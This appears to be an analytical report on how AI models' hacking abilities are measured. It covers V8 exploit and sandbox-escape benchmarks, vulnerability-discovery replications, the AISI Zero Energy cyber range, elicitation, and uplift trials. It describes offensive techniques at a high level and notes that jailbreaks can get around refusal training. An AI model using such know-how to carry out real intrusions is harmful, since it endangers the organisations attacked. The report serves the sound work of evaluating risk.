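Lee and Brumley gave the models the patch for each flaw, which largely reveals where the flaw is. The benchmark therefore tests exploitation and provides very little evidence about discovery. V8's normal defences stayed on. A program graded the exploits and rearranged the memory between rounds, so a model could not succeed by reusing an address it had memorised or seen once. Each model had three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt. A turn is one round of thinking and one tool use.

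The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage in at least one of its three attempts in the standard setup.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Access outside the sandbox | Full code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
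| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cheng and colleagues wrote that all the models could "reach or trigger" the flaws. All nine reached the faulty code almost every time, but the number of flaws each one triggered ranged from 5 to 37. Overall, the models failed to trigger the flaw in slightly more than half the cases.

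Anthropic's figure of 21 for Mythos Preview counts every flaw on which the model achieved full code execution in either of two setups. It succeeded on 18 flaws in the standard setup and on 16 in a second setup, where the testing software sent it extra prompts, such as a warning that its turns were running out. No other model succeeded on any flaw in either setup. GPT-5.5 succeeded on one when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex, and the public leaderboard later listed it with two.

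General ability predicts the broad order in the table fairly well. Among Anthropic's models, for instance, the results follow size, with Mythos Preview far ahead, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 close together, and the small Haiku 4.5 last. Among the strongest public models, though, the order changes from one stage to the next. GPT-5.5 triggered the most flaws, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control inside the sandbox more often.

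The hardest result to predict from general scores is the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, where one model built 18 complete exploits and the other built none. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests a wide range of tasks done by typing commands, GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% and Mythos Preview 82%. Mythos Preview was ahead on some other general tests, including a demanding coding benchmark, but none of these scores indicated such a large gap in building exploits.

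Much of that gap comes from the sandbox escape. Mythos Preview gained control inside the sandbox on 35 flaws and escaped on 21 of them, or 60%. GPT-5.5 escaped on 2 of 13. Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 had 38 chances between them and never escaped. If each model were equally reliable at every stage, the results would not look like this. Lee and Brumley doubt that more turns would have helped, because failed attempts stalled with widely varying amounts of their budget left.

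The size of the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 depends on the scoring. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports leaderboard averages of 9.90 of the 16 abilities for Mythos Preview and 5.51 for GPT-5.5, a ratio of less than two to one. If only full code execution counts, the same leaderboard shows 21 for Mythos Preview and 2 for GPT-5.5. A linear prediction from general benchmark scores might have come close to the first ratio, but it would have missed the second badly.

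Other exploit tests also show a large advance by Mythos Preview. *ExploitGym* (2026) covers ordinary programs and the Linux kernel as well as V8, and lets testers switch individual defences on and off. Cheng and colleagues report that, with the defences off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. The ExploitGym team told Epoch that only 60 to 70% of the flaws allow full code execution, so 157 is between 25 and 29% of what was possible. Anthropic also tested its models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next-best model, largely because it was the only one to exploit every contract.

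### Finding flaws in the first place

Epoch found much weaker evidence of a leap in vulnerability discovery. The available benchmarks were too easy to show differences between the best models, so Epoch counted publicly recorded vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations. In April, the number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. A better model could explain the rise, but so could the extra searching that Anthropic's usage credits paid for.

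Curl, a widely used library for transferring data, provides a cleaner comparison because its maintainers had reportedly already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was notably better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are serious. However, curl is only one library, and it may have had few flaws left to find after the earlier searches.

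AISLE ran the best known of several tests of small models on the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the firm's Stanislav Fort describes giving eight models the single function that contained a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight found it, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. On a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, one small model reconstructed the whole problem while another labelled the code robust.

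Besides the location, the FreeBSD test prompt revealed that the function handles network data and that one of the lengths comes from the incoming packet, which strongly hints at how an attack would work. Fort acknowledges that asking for vulnerabilities probably encouraged the models to report one.

A reader then tried one of the models on the repaired function, and it reported a vulnerability there too. Fort ran the same check three times on each of six models. Only one classified the repaired code as safe every time, and three were wrong every time. If a model gives the same warning before and after the repair, the warning is weak evidence that the model has understood the flaw.

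Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much pointing models to the faulty code helps them identify a flaw. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw and then only the faulty function, with eight attempts at each. With the whole file, the models named the right function as their main finding in 2 of 40 attempts. With the function alone, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the flaw and part of how it worked in all 16 of their attempts. Semgrep used a simple prompt, so better tooling would probably have narrowed the difference.

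*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* describes how critics widely cited Fort's result as evidence that Anthropic had greatly overstated what Mythos Preview could do. But Fort wrote that his experiments did not show that small models could find and exploit the FreeBSD flaw unaided. He argued that a good system around a cheap model can do much of the searching, and that the system matters more than the model. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles as small open models* covered AISLE's work and a second replication, and noted that both left open the possibility that Mythos Preview is better at building exploits. ExploitBench has since confirmed this advantage.

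Fort also argues that no model is consistently best for security, because the rankings changed completely from one of his tasks to the next. In one exercise, models were shown a short program that looked vulnerable but was safe. Several small models answered correctly, while most of the larger, more expensive ones failed. That would be a large residual, but a single exercise can't show whether the difference came from skill or from the wording of the task. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports uneven ability within one model, GPT-5.4-nano, which could spot a kernel flaw more than 20 years old but could not reliably put its answer in a standard data format.

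These tests also help explain why people draw such different conclusions about general scores. Nearly every model passes when testers supply the faulty function, and nearly every model fails when they supply much less, so in both cases extra general ability appears to make no difference. A test can show the effect of general ability only if some models pass it and others fail.

### Was the cyber jump larger than the general one?

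If cyber ability closely followed general ability, Mythos Preview would be about equally far ahead of the trend in both. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into a cyber version of its index. On that version, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

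The lead was probably smaller on the general index. Epoch had not released an official score for Mythos Preview when the writer Benjamin Todd discussed the question, so outsiders made their own estimates. *How good is Mythos?* put the model one to two months ahead of the trend, depending on the choice of benchmarks, with uncertainty ranges from one month behind to 4.5 months ahead. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also argued that the model was "not actually far off trend" on the index. He relied on a graph by Ramez Naam, and forecastingaifutures noticed that at least one older model's score on it does not match the public figure. But the separate estimate in *How good is Mythos?* also suggests a small lead.

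Taken at face value, these figures leave a residual of five or six months. The difference is probably real, but this is far from certain, because a lead of about four months in both cyber and general ability would fit within both sets of ranges. The general estimate is also sensitive to small changes in score. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-month lead amounts to just over two points, and leaving out a single coding benchmark would lower Mythos Preview's estimated score by 0.9 points.

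The estimates on the public index suggest that Mythos Preview improved more at hacking than in general. Most of that difference disappears on Anthropic's own general index, where the model is five to seven months ahead of trend, about as far as on Epoch's cyber index. However, Anthropic's trend line includes only its own models, so its baseline differs from the one behind Epoch's cyber estimate. The public index is a fairer comparison.

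Harder tests and a stronger checkpoint raised the estimate of Mythos Preview's cyber lead from under one month to seven months within a few weeks. *How good is Mythos?* pooled the cyber results available in early May and put Mythos Preview less than a month ahead of trend, with GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead. That estimate came before the results from ExploitBench and ExploitGym. It also relied partly on AISI's tests of an early checkpoint, which Epoch says was much weaker than the version Anthropic gave to its partners. Epoch adds that the best models had nearly reached the maximum score on several of the older benchmarks, so those tests could no longer separate them.

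General scores are therefore most useful for deciding which models to test. A developer that knew only that its new model scored about 160 on the index would have been right to expect it to be good at hacking, and to run demanding exploit tests before releasing it. But the developer could not have known whether the model would build 18 complete exploits for V8 or none.

A high general score is better evidence of cyber ability than a low score is of its absence, because a developer can train a model specifically for security. Epoch cautions that highly specialised models may score low on its index despite being very capable in their own field. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) presents an 8-billion-parameter security model that is competitive with much larger models on six cybersecurity benchmarks. Those benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning rather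 than the ability to produce working exploits, and the results come from the model's own developers. Even so, anyone screening models by general score would also need to check what each one was trained on.

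## What do tests of hacking skill show, and what do they miss?

A high general score is a good reason to test a model's hacking skill directly. But a "cyber benchmark" can be anything from a multiple-choice exam to a two-day attack on a simulated company, so a score means little until we know which kind of test produced it. The table lists the main kinds, starting with those that give the weakest evidence that a model could carry out a real attack.

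| Type of test | What the model receives | What counts as success | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | a question, usually with a choice of answers | picking the right answer | any use of the knowledge |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | a small system with a deliberate weakness, and a command line | retrieving a hidden string | searching a large system, avoiding detection |
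| Reproducing a known flaw | a real program and a description of the flaw | triggering the flaw, for example with a crash | finding the flaw, doing damage with it |
| Building an exploit | a real program and details of the flaw | gaining a defined degree of control | finding the flaw, getting the exploit to a victim |
| Attacking a cyber range | access to a simulated network, and a goal | reaching the goal | real users and, usually, defenders |

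### Knowing about a flaw and using it

Knowledge questions are cheap to run and easy to mark. Those in *CyberCertBench* come from websites where people share practice material for professional security exams, so a model may have seen some of the answers in training. Many of the questions are also easy. To make a harder version, the researchers dropped every question that at least two of three very small models answered correctly, which removed about half the exam questions. Yet no model scored above 62.4% on questions about configuring one manufacturer's security products, below the typical pass mark of about 80%.

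Amazon's tests of its Nova 2.0 Lite model show that a model can know a lot about security without being equally good at hacking. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy above 85% on general tests of security knowledge. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, the model did 7.5% better than the earlier Nova 1.0 Pro. The gain came mostly from easy and very easy tasks, and it equals three tasks if the 7.5% means percentage points.

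One of the harder tasks involved a program that passed a user's text to a printing function in an unsafe way, which lets an attacker change values in the program's memory. Nova 2.0 Lite found the flaw by examining the compiled program. It worked out which value to change and what the new value should be, but it never built an exploit to make the change. In another task, it immediately saw the weakness in a badly designed encryption scheme and wrote a program that decrypted the message, which took little work once it understood the weakness.

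Amazon's testers also used Hack The Box, a platform with realistic practice networks. They first let the model work alone, then gave it extra context where it failed, and finally had a person work with it. They saw only a marginal improvement on cloud-security tasks, within 10% of the human baseline, and concluded that the model was below Amazon's capability threshold.

Krishna and colleagues are generous in suggesting that Nova's strengths "naturally align" with education and defence. A model that doesn't produce an exploit may be unable to, or its refusal training may be preventing it. The difference matters because an attacker could get around refusal training with a prompt known as a jailbreak. Testers can separate the two explanations by repeating the test on a version of the model without that training.

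### What a captured flag leaves out

In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection is fairly candid about the limits of capture-the-flag tests. It tested Beam, its first open-weight model, on 50 tasks from the security firm Irregular. For each task, Beam could run up to 1,000 commands in an isolated computer environment to find the flag. In some tasks it could read the target's code, and in others it had to probe the target from outside. Beam passed a task only if it gave the exact flag. Irregular keeps the tasks private, so Beam is unlikely to have memorised the solutions.

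Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy tasks and about half of the 21 medium ones. It solved the second-highest number of hard tasks of the models compared, but failed the single expert task. Reflection says Beam handles routine exploitation reliably. That overstates its results, because Beam failed five easy tasks, while most of the other models solved all or nearly all of the easy ones. A model can trail on easy tasks and still be near the top on hard ones, as Beam did, which is a reason to look at more than the total score.

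Reflection acknowledges that someone has planted each flag for the model to find. The tasks do not require a model to keep access to a system over time, search for new flaws on a large scale or attack a well-defended real target. The company therefore calls strong performance "necessary but not sufficient evidence of real-world offensive uplift". It is right that strong performance is not sufficient, but it is not necessary either, because a model that is poor at these puzzles could still help a criminal with another part of an attack, such as writing a convincing email to steal an employee's password.

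### From a crash to a new flaw

In tests such as CyberGym, a model has to reproduce known flaws in real software. It can skip most of the search, and the test ends once it has triggered the flaw. Turning that flaw into a complete exploit can take much more work. In the V8 exploit evaluation, GPT-5.5 triggered 27 flaws but turned none of them into a complete exploit in the standard setup.

A test of exploit-building requires the model to take control of the program, so success is much closer to what an attacker needs. But the testers still supply the flaw. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite instead has models look for zero-days in real software and hardware. Irregular also has a set of complete attack tasks called CyScenarioBench. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* uses both suites to compare OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

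| Success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra was clearly better, but the difficulty labels predicted the results poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard tasks than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard tasks than on medium ones. This may be chance, but it would also fit AISI's observation that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and can easily complete others that people find hard. Either way, a claim that a model solves "hard" or "expert" tasks needs a description of the tasks.

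### Zero Energy

AISI's earlier ranges tested whether a model could string many steps together, but they were artificial because their designers had placed vulnerabilities in a sequence that guaranteed a route to the goal. AISI then built Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no planted route. AISI published the first results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range*.

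Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. The network uses Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions across an organisation's Windows machines. It has three separate Active Directory installations, called "forests", for the corporate offices, network management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, and the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic. The network also has endpoint protection, software that monitors individual machines for malicious activity.

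Each model started on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. The model could connect to the network but had no login details. Its goal was to recover the password hash of the research domain's built-in Administrator account. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and Windows systems often accept this kind of hash in place of the password. Anyone with the hash could take control of the Windows machines in the research part of the network. AISI gave the models no hints and no internet access.

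The table gives the results, with 95% intervals calculated from the counts.

| Model | Runs solved | 95% interval | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72–100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | | |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Counting that run as a failure would lower the bottom of the model's interval to about 62% but would not change the overall conclusion. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

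Without a planted route, the models had to do something close to security research. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It makes Zero Energy stronger evidence of real attack ability than captured flags, because an attacker facing a real network, unlike someone solving a puzzle, doesn't know that a solution exists.

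### Was the attack easier than a real one?

The range's most serious problem was a configuration error in its router, which let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected services and the servers that check passwords without first breaking into any of the outward-facing machines. AISI had not intended to give them this access, and described their actual starting point as one of "assumed compromise". The results therefore show what the models can do once they are inside a network, but very little about whether they could get in. AISI plans to fix the isolation and test the models from both outside and inside the network.

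The router error is less of a problem for the comparison between models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed, so if it had the same unintended advantage, the two Astra models are better at this kind of attack.

AISI also had to turn off a group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because they did not work well on the simulated machines. Credential Guard makes it harder to steal password hashes from a computer's memory, which intruders often use to move through a Windows network. It might have blocked some of the routes the models took, or only slowed the models down. The machines also lacked security updates issued from September onwards.

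The network also had no security team, human or AI, to investigate an alert or disconnect a machine, though its endpoint protection could react automatically. The median run took 15 hours, which would give a real team a fair amount of time to notice something. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

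AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. That was the right choice for measuring ability, but it means ordinary users of the public versions should not expect the same results.

However, Zero Energy has no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that build up in a real company. Haigh thought it might be more secure than many live networks. Help Net Security reports that he considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. The range is also small and runs entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations rely partly on cloud services. Those services might be easier or harder for a model to attack, but we can't learn which from this test.

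### Elicitation

A test without defenders could lead people to overstate the danger from a model, even if it measured the model's ability perfectly. Poor elicitation (weak tools, unhelpful prompts or too small a computing budget) makes a model look less able than it is. One test can have both faults, and they do not cancel out. Adding a security team to a cyber range would make the test more realistic, but it would still underestimate a model that the testers stopped too early.

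If a model completes a task without a leaked answer or an accidental shortcut, it can do that task under those conditions, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better setup. This is why AISI describes the Zero Energy results as showing the models' minimum capabilities. That description is reasonable for an attack that starts inside the network, but not for one that starts outside, because the router error let the models skip the work of getting in.

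A language model on its own only produces text. To let it attack anything, testers connect it to a program called a harness, or scaffold, which runs the commands the model writes and returns the output. A good harness may also keep notes for the model during a long attack, or prompt it to try something else when it gets stuck. Reflection tested Beam with an in-house harness that it had not adapted for security work, and expects a stronger one could raise the score materially. AISI thinks a better harness, a bigger budget or a person guiding the model could improve on its Zero Energy results.

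The effect of the computing budget is easier to measure. When AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, its time-horizon estimate for the same models rose about sevenfold.

Even 50 million tokens would often have been too few for Zero Energy. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million, so at least six of its 12 successful runs used well over 50 million. If AISI had stopped every run at 50 million, it would have recorded a success rate of at most 50%, unless the model had used its tokens more efficiently. At 2.5 million, the model would probably have failed every time, and a reader who saw only that score might have concluded that the network was safe from it.

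A time limit can also create a difference between models that would otherwise tie. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had perfect scores on Zero Energy, but a limit of 24 hours per run would have put the newer model ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra would still have solved it at least half the time, since half its runs took no more than about 15 hours, while GPT-6 Astra would have solved it in at most 5 of its 11 completed runs. Both sets of scores would be correct, but the 24-hour scores would measure what a model can do in a day rather than what it can do eventually.

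The number of attempts matters too. If a model succeeds on a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 20% of the time has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and an 89% chance in ten. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short, self-contained tasks at least once, but it reports average success rates for CyScenarioBench, so the two results are not comparable. Success in at least one attempt is more relevant to an attacker who can practise on a private copy of a program, where failures waste only time and money. The average success rate is a better guide to an attack on a live network, where one failed attempt may alert the defenders.

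### How quickly the tests wear out

A test is saturated when the best models score at or near the maximum. It can still show that a model has reached that level, but it can no longer rank those that have. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 solved 99% of AISI's practitioner-level capture-the-flag tasks. Even a much more capable model could score at most one percentage point higher on them.

Models now saturate cyber tests within months. In May 2026 the best result on ExploitBench, the V8 test, was 21 complete exploits out of 41, by Mythos Preview. In September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market when AISI published the results. Engadget reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, "We expected this range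 to hold for a lot longer."

A perfect score can also overstate how well a model would exploit new flaws. OpenAI also ran GPT-6 Astra on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39.0% on that version. It may have done better on the original because its training data included public analyses of the older flaws, or because the newer flaws are harder to exploit. The two scores don't separate these explanations, but the 39% is the better guide for a developer estimating how well the model would exploit next month's flaws.

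Sometimes a test that was impossible for one model is easy for the next. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. This shows that GPT-6 Astra is more capable, but not by how much, because it might have only just reached the level required or might be far beyond it. Irregular's tests give a better idea of the gap. On CyScenarioBench and the hard FrontierCyber tasks, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was a little over twice that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a large improvement but a less dramatic one than the Zero Energy result suggests.

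Testers can learn more from a saturated test by measuring how long runs take and what they cost. The two Astra models succeeded equally often at Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run was 2.8 times as fast and cost 61% less. Those differences matter to an attacker with many targets.

Short-lived tests also make it difficult to follow progress over several years. If one test compares models A and B, and a harder one compares C and D, we can't use the results to compare C with A unless some model has taken both tests. AISI published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, and it still expects to test models from other developers, so its results don't compare the Astra models with Mythos Preview. Infosecurity Magazine nevertheless wrote that they revealed the Astra models to be far more capable at finding attack paths. The Astra models probably are more capable, but the ExploitBench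 scores are better evidence of progress since Mythos Preview, although they measure building exploits rather than finding a way through a network.

### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison of two models needs at least the same tasks, tools, budget, safeguard setting and number of runs. The tests behind published scores often differ in several of these. According to noze, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 17.5% for Mythos Preview in an earlier test. But the earlier test had a two-hour limit and the programs' defences were switched off. Unless OpenAI used the same settings, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models.

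Giving both models "the same tools" can mean putting them in an identical harness or spending equal effort to find the best harness for each. An identical harness isolates the difference between the models, but it may happen to suit one of them better. Finding the best harness for each is closer to what a skilled attacker would do. The choice can matter, since GPT-5.5 produced no V8 exploits in the standard setup but one in OpenAI's own coding tool. Ideally, testers would report both results.

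The budget is similarly ambiguous, because the same number of tokens can cost different amounts and take different lengths of time on different models. A criminal with $500 to spend would care what each model can do for that money, while a defender wondering how soon to expect a break-in would care what each can do in a given time. Testers should set the limit that fits their question and also report the other two quantities.

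Testing with safeguards on can make a more capable model score lower than a weaker one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If the models refused CyScenarioBench tasks at those rates and solved the rest at their usual rates (59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol), GPT-6 Astra would solve about 5% of all the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol about 11%. Real refusals would not follow this arithmetic exactly. Still, a comparison of ability needs safeguards off for both models, while a comparison of what the public can obtain needs each model's normal safeguards on.

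Comparing two models also takes enough runs of each. Separating success rates of 30% and 20% takes roughly 300 attempts per model, which would cost about $179,000 in total for the two Astra models at the median costs from Zero Energy. Few academic groups could easily pay that for one comparison, but a government or a leading developer could.

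## How much do these models help real attackers?

A model's uplift can be written as a subtraction:

uplift = results with the model − results with the means already available

How much a model helps an attacker is the difference between the attacker's results with it and without it, which might be measured in intrusions per month, money stolen or hours saved. A test score gives neither result, because it measures the model on its own.

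A model can assist a person with an attack, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls "uplift", or carry out the whole attack itself, which the paper calls "autonomy". The subtraction above covers both, since someone who has a model attack a company on its own also achieves more than they could without it. But the two need different evidence. When a model only assists, the result depends on how well the person asks and whether they can use the answer. The person's skill matters much less if the model acts alone, and one person can start many attacks at once.

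### Many poor attempts can beat a few good ones

Imagine a criminal crew that makes 10 careful attempts a month to break into companies, of which 5% succeed. It can expect 0.5 intrusions a month. The crew then starts using a model that works mostly alone, and makes 200 attempts a month. These are cruder and only 3% succeed, but the crew can now expect 6 intrusions. The uplift is 5.5 intrusions a month, although each attempt is worse than before. (All the numbers are invented.)

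Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split the expected harm from a type of attack into four factors:

expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

"Efficacy uplift" is the chance that an attack succeeds with the model divided by the chance without it, and "volume uplift" is the same ratio for the total number of attempts. Suppose a crew makes 10 attempts a month without the model, each with a 5% chance of success, and 200 a month with it, each with a 3% chance. Its efficacy uplift is 0.6 and its volume uplift is 20, so its expected intrusions rise 12 times, from 0.5 to 6 a month. Anyone who looked only at the success rate would conclude that the model had made the crew 40% worse. The model can also add attackers. If it let three groups of beginners who had never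 tried an attack do as well as the crew, the expected total would rise to 24 intrusions a month.

Defenders will not stand still, though. The table shows how the crew's results change if they respond.

| Situation | Attempts per month | Success rate | Expected intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Model, no response from defenders | 200 | 3% | 6 |
| Model, but defenders repair half the flaws the crew relies on | 200 | 1.5% | 3 |
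| Model, but defenders recognise and block the crew after 50 attempts | 50 | 3% | 1.5 |
| Model, and defenders do both | 50 | 1.5% | 0.75 |

Even when defenders do both, the crew does slightly better than it did without the model. If the crew still made all 200 attempts, defenders would have to cut its success rate to 0.25% to cancel the uplift.

Defenders can also catch intruders after the break-in. Suppose the crew got what it wanted from half of its careful intrusions but gets it from only a tenth of its noisy ones. Its successful thefts then rise from 0.25 to 0.6 a month, a 2.4-fold increase, while its break-ins rise 12-fold. A crew that cares about money would judge the model by the increase in thefts.

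It's not clear that the number of attempts matters this much in practice. Murray and colleagues built nine attack scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage, and estimated how the best AI of October 2025 changed each factor in the expected harm. Expected harm rose in seven of the nine, most of all for phishing. But the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor to the change. Their reasons were that more attempts bring more risk from the police and that attackers lack the infrastructure for them. If that is right, real attackers might never make close to 200 attempts.

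These estimates are weak evidence, however. Nine human experts provided estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Language models produced the estimates for the other eight scenarios. When the models were also used on the ransomware scenario, their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower than the experts', so they may have underestimated such quantities in the other scenarios too. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They also left out how defenders would adapt, because they thought attackers would probably adopt AI faster.

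### Trials with volunteers

The direct way to measure uplift is to give a model to some people, withhold it from others and compare the results. Few researchers have done this for hacking, and most of their studies used models that are now old.

AISI commissioned the best trial so far from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI between September 2025 and January 2026. The participants, who ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, attempted three attack chains covering network operations, taking control of an operating system, and finding and exploiting flaws. Those with AI could use models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

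On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. But most of the estimates, including those for speed, were not statistically significant.

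This is weak evidence that the models were useless. If 30% of novices can complete a chain unaided and AI raises that to 48%, a trial needs roughly 110 novices in each group to detect the difference four times out of five. RAND had 157 people across all skill levels. The harder chains couldn't show much either, because the completion rate stays at zero if a model helps beginners get close to finishing but no further. The models' safeguards were also on, and half of the people with AI had a request refused. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-ups.

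Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that the model gave novices some basic skills or the motivation to carry on. In terms of the four factors, such a model would increase the number of attackers more than any one attacker's chance of success.

A smaller study found a larger benefit on a narrower task, reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original code. Attackers and defenders both need it. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs to analyse, with AI help on one, chosen at random. The models dated from 2024 and earlier, with GPT-4o as the default. Two researchers marked each person's written explanation out of 8, and the study divided this score by the time taken.

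With AI, the novices' rate of understanding rose by about 98%, from 0.04 points per minute to 0.07, which was statistically indistinguishable from the experts' rate. Experts gained little, and the model sometimes misled them about vulnerabilities. The size of the novices' gain is doubtful, though, because elsewhere the paper gives their rate without AI as 0.06, which would make the improvement much smaller. Breaking into a company also takes much more than understanding a program.

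The order of the tasks matters too. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes a study in which 62 Meta employees spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different one with both a search engine and Meta's Llama 3 405B. Everyone used the model second, so practice or tiredness could have changed the results as much as the model did. Basque and colleagues avoided this problem by randomising which program came with help.

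Researchers also disagree about who gains most. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a contest run by Hack The Box, whose practice networks Amazon used. In the contest, 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled teams did worse with it, the opposite of what RAND found. But the contest did not assign AI use at random, so the teams that used it may have differed in other ways. Neither result is firm enough to settle whether experts or beginners are the bigger worry.

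### When the person becomes the bottleneck

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 participants in a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges, and read the 2,299 messages exchanged with an AI assistant. Teams gave the assistant larger and larger tasks as the contest went on. Their poor prompting and failure to provide context often held them back, rather than the model's reasoning. All 41 had access to the assistant, so the study can't show how much it helped them.

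Tang and colleagues also let AI agents attempt the same challenges alone. They tried 12 combinations of agent software and Claude models. The best scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost about $96.

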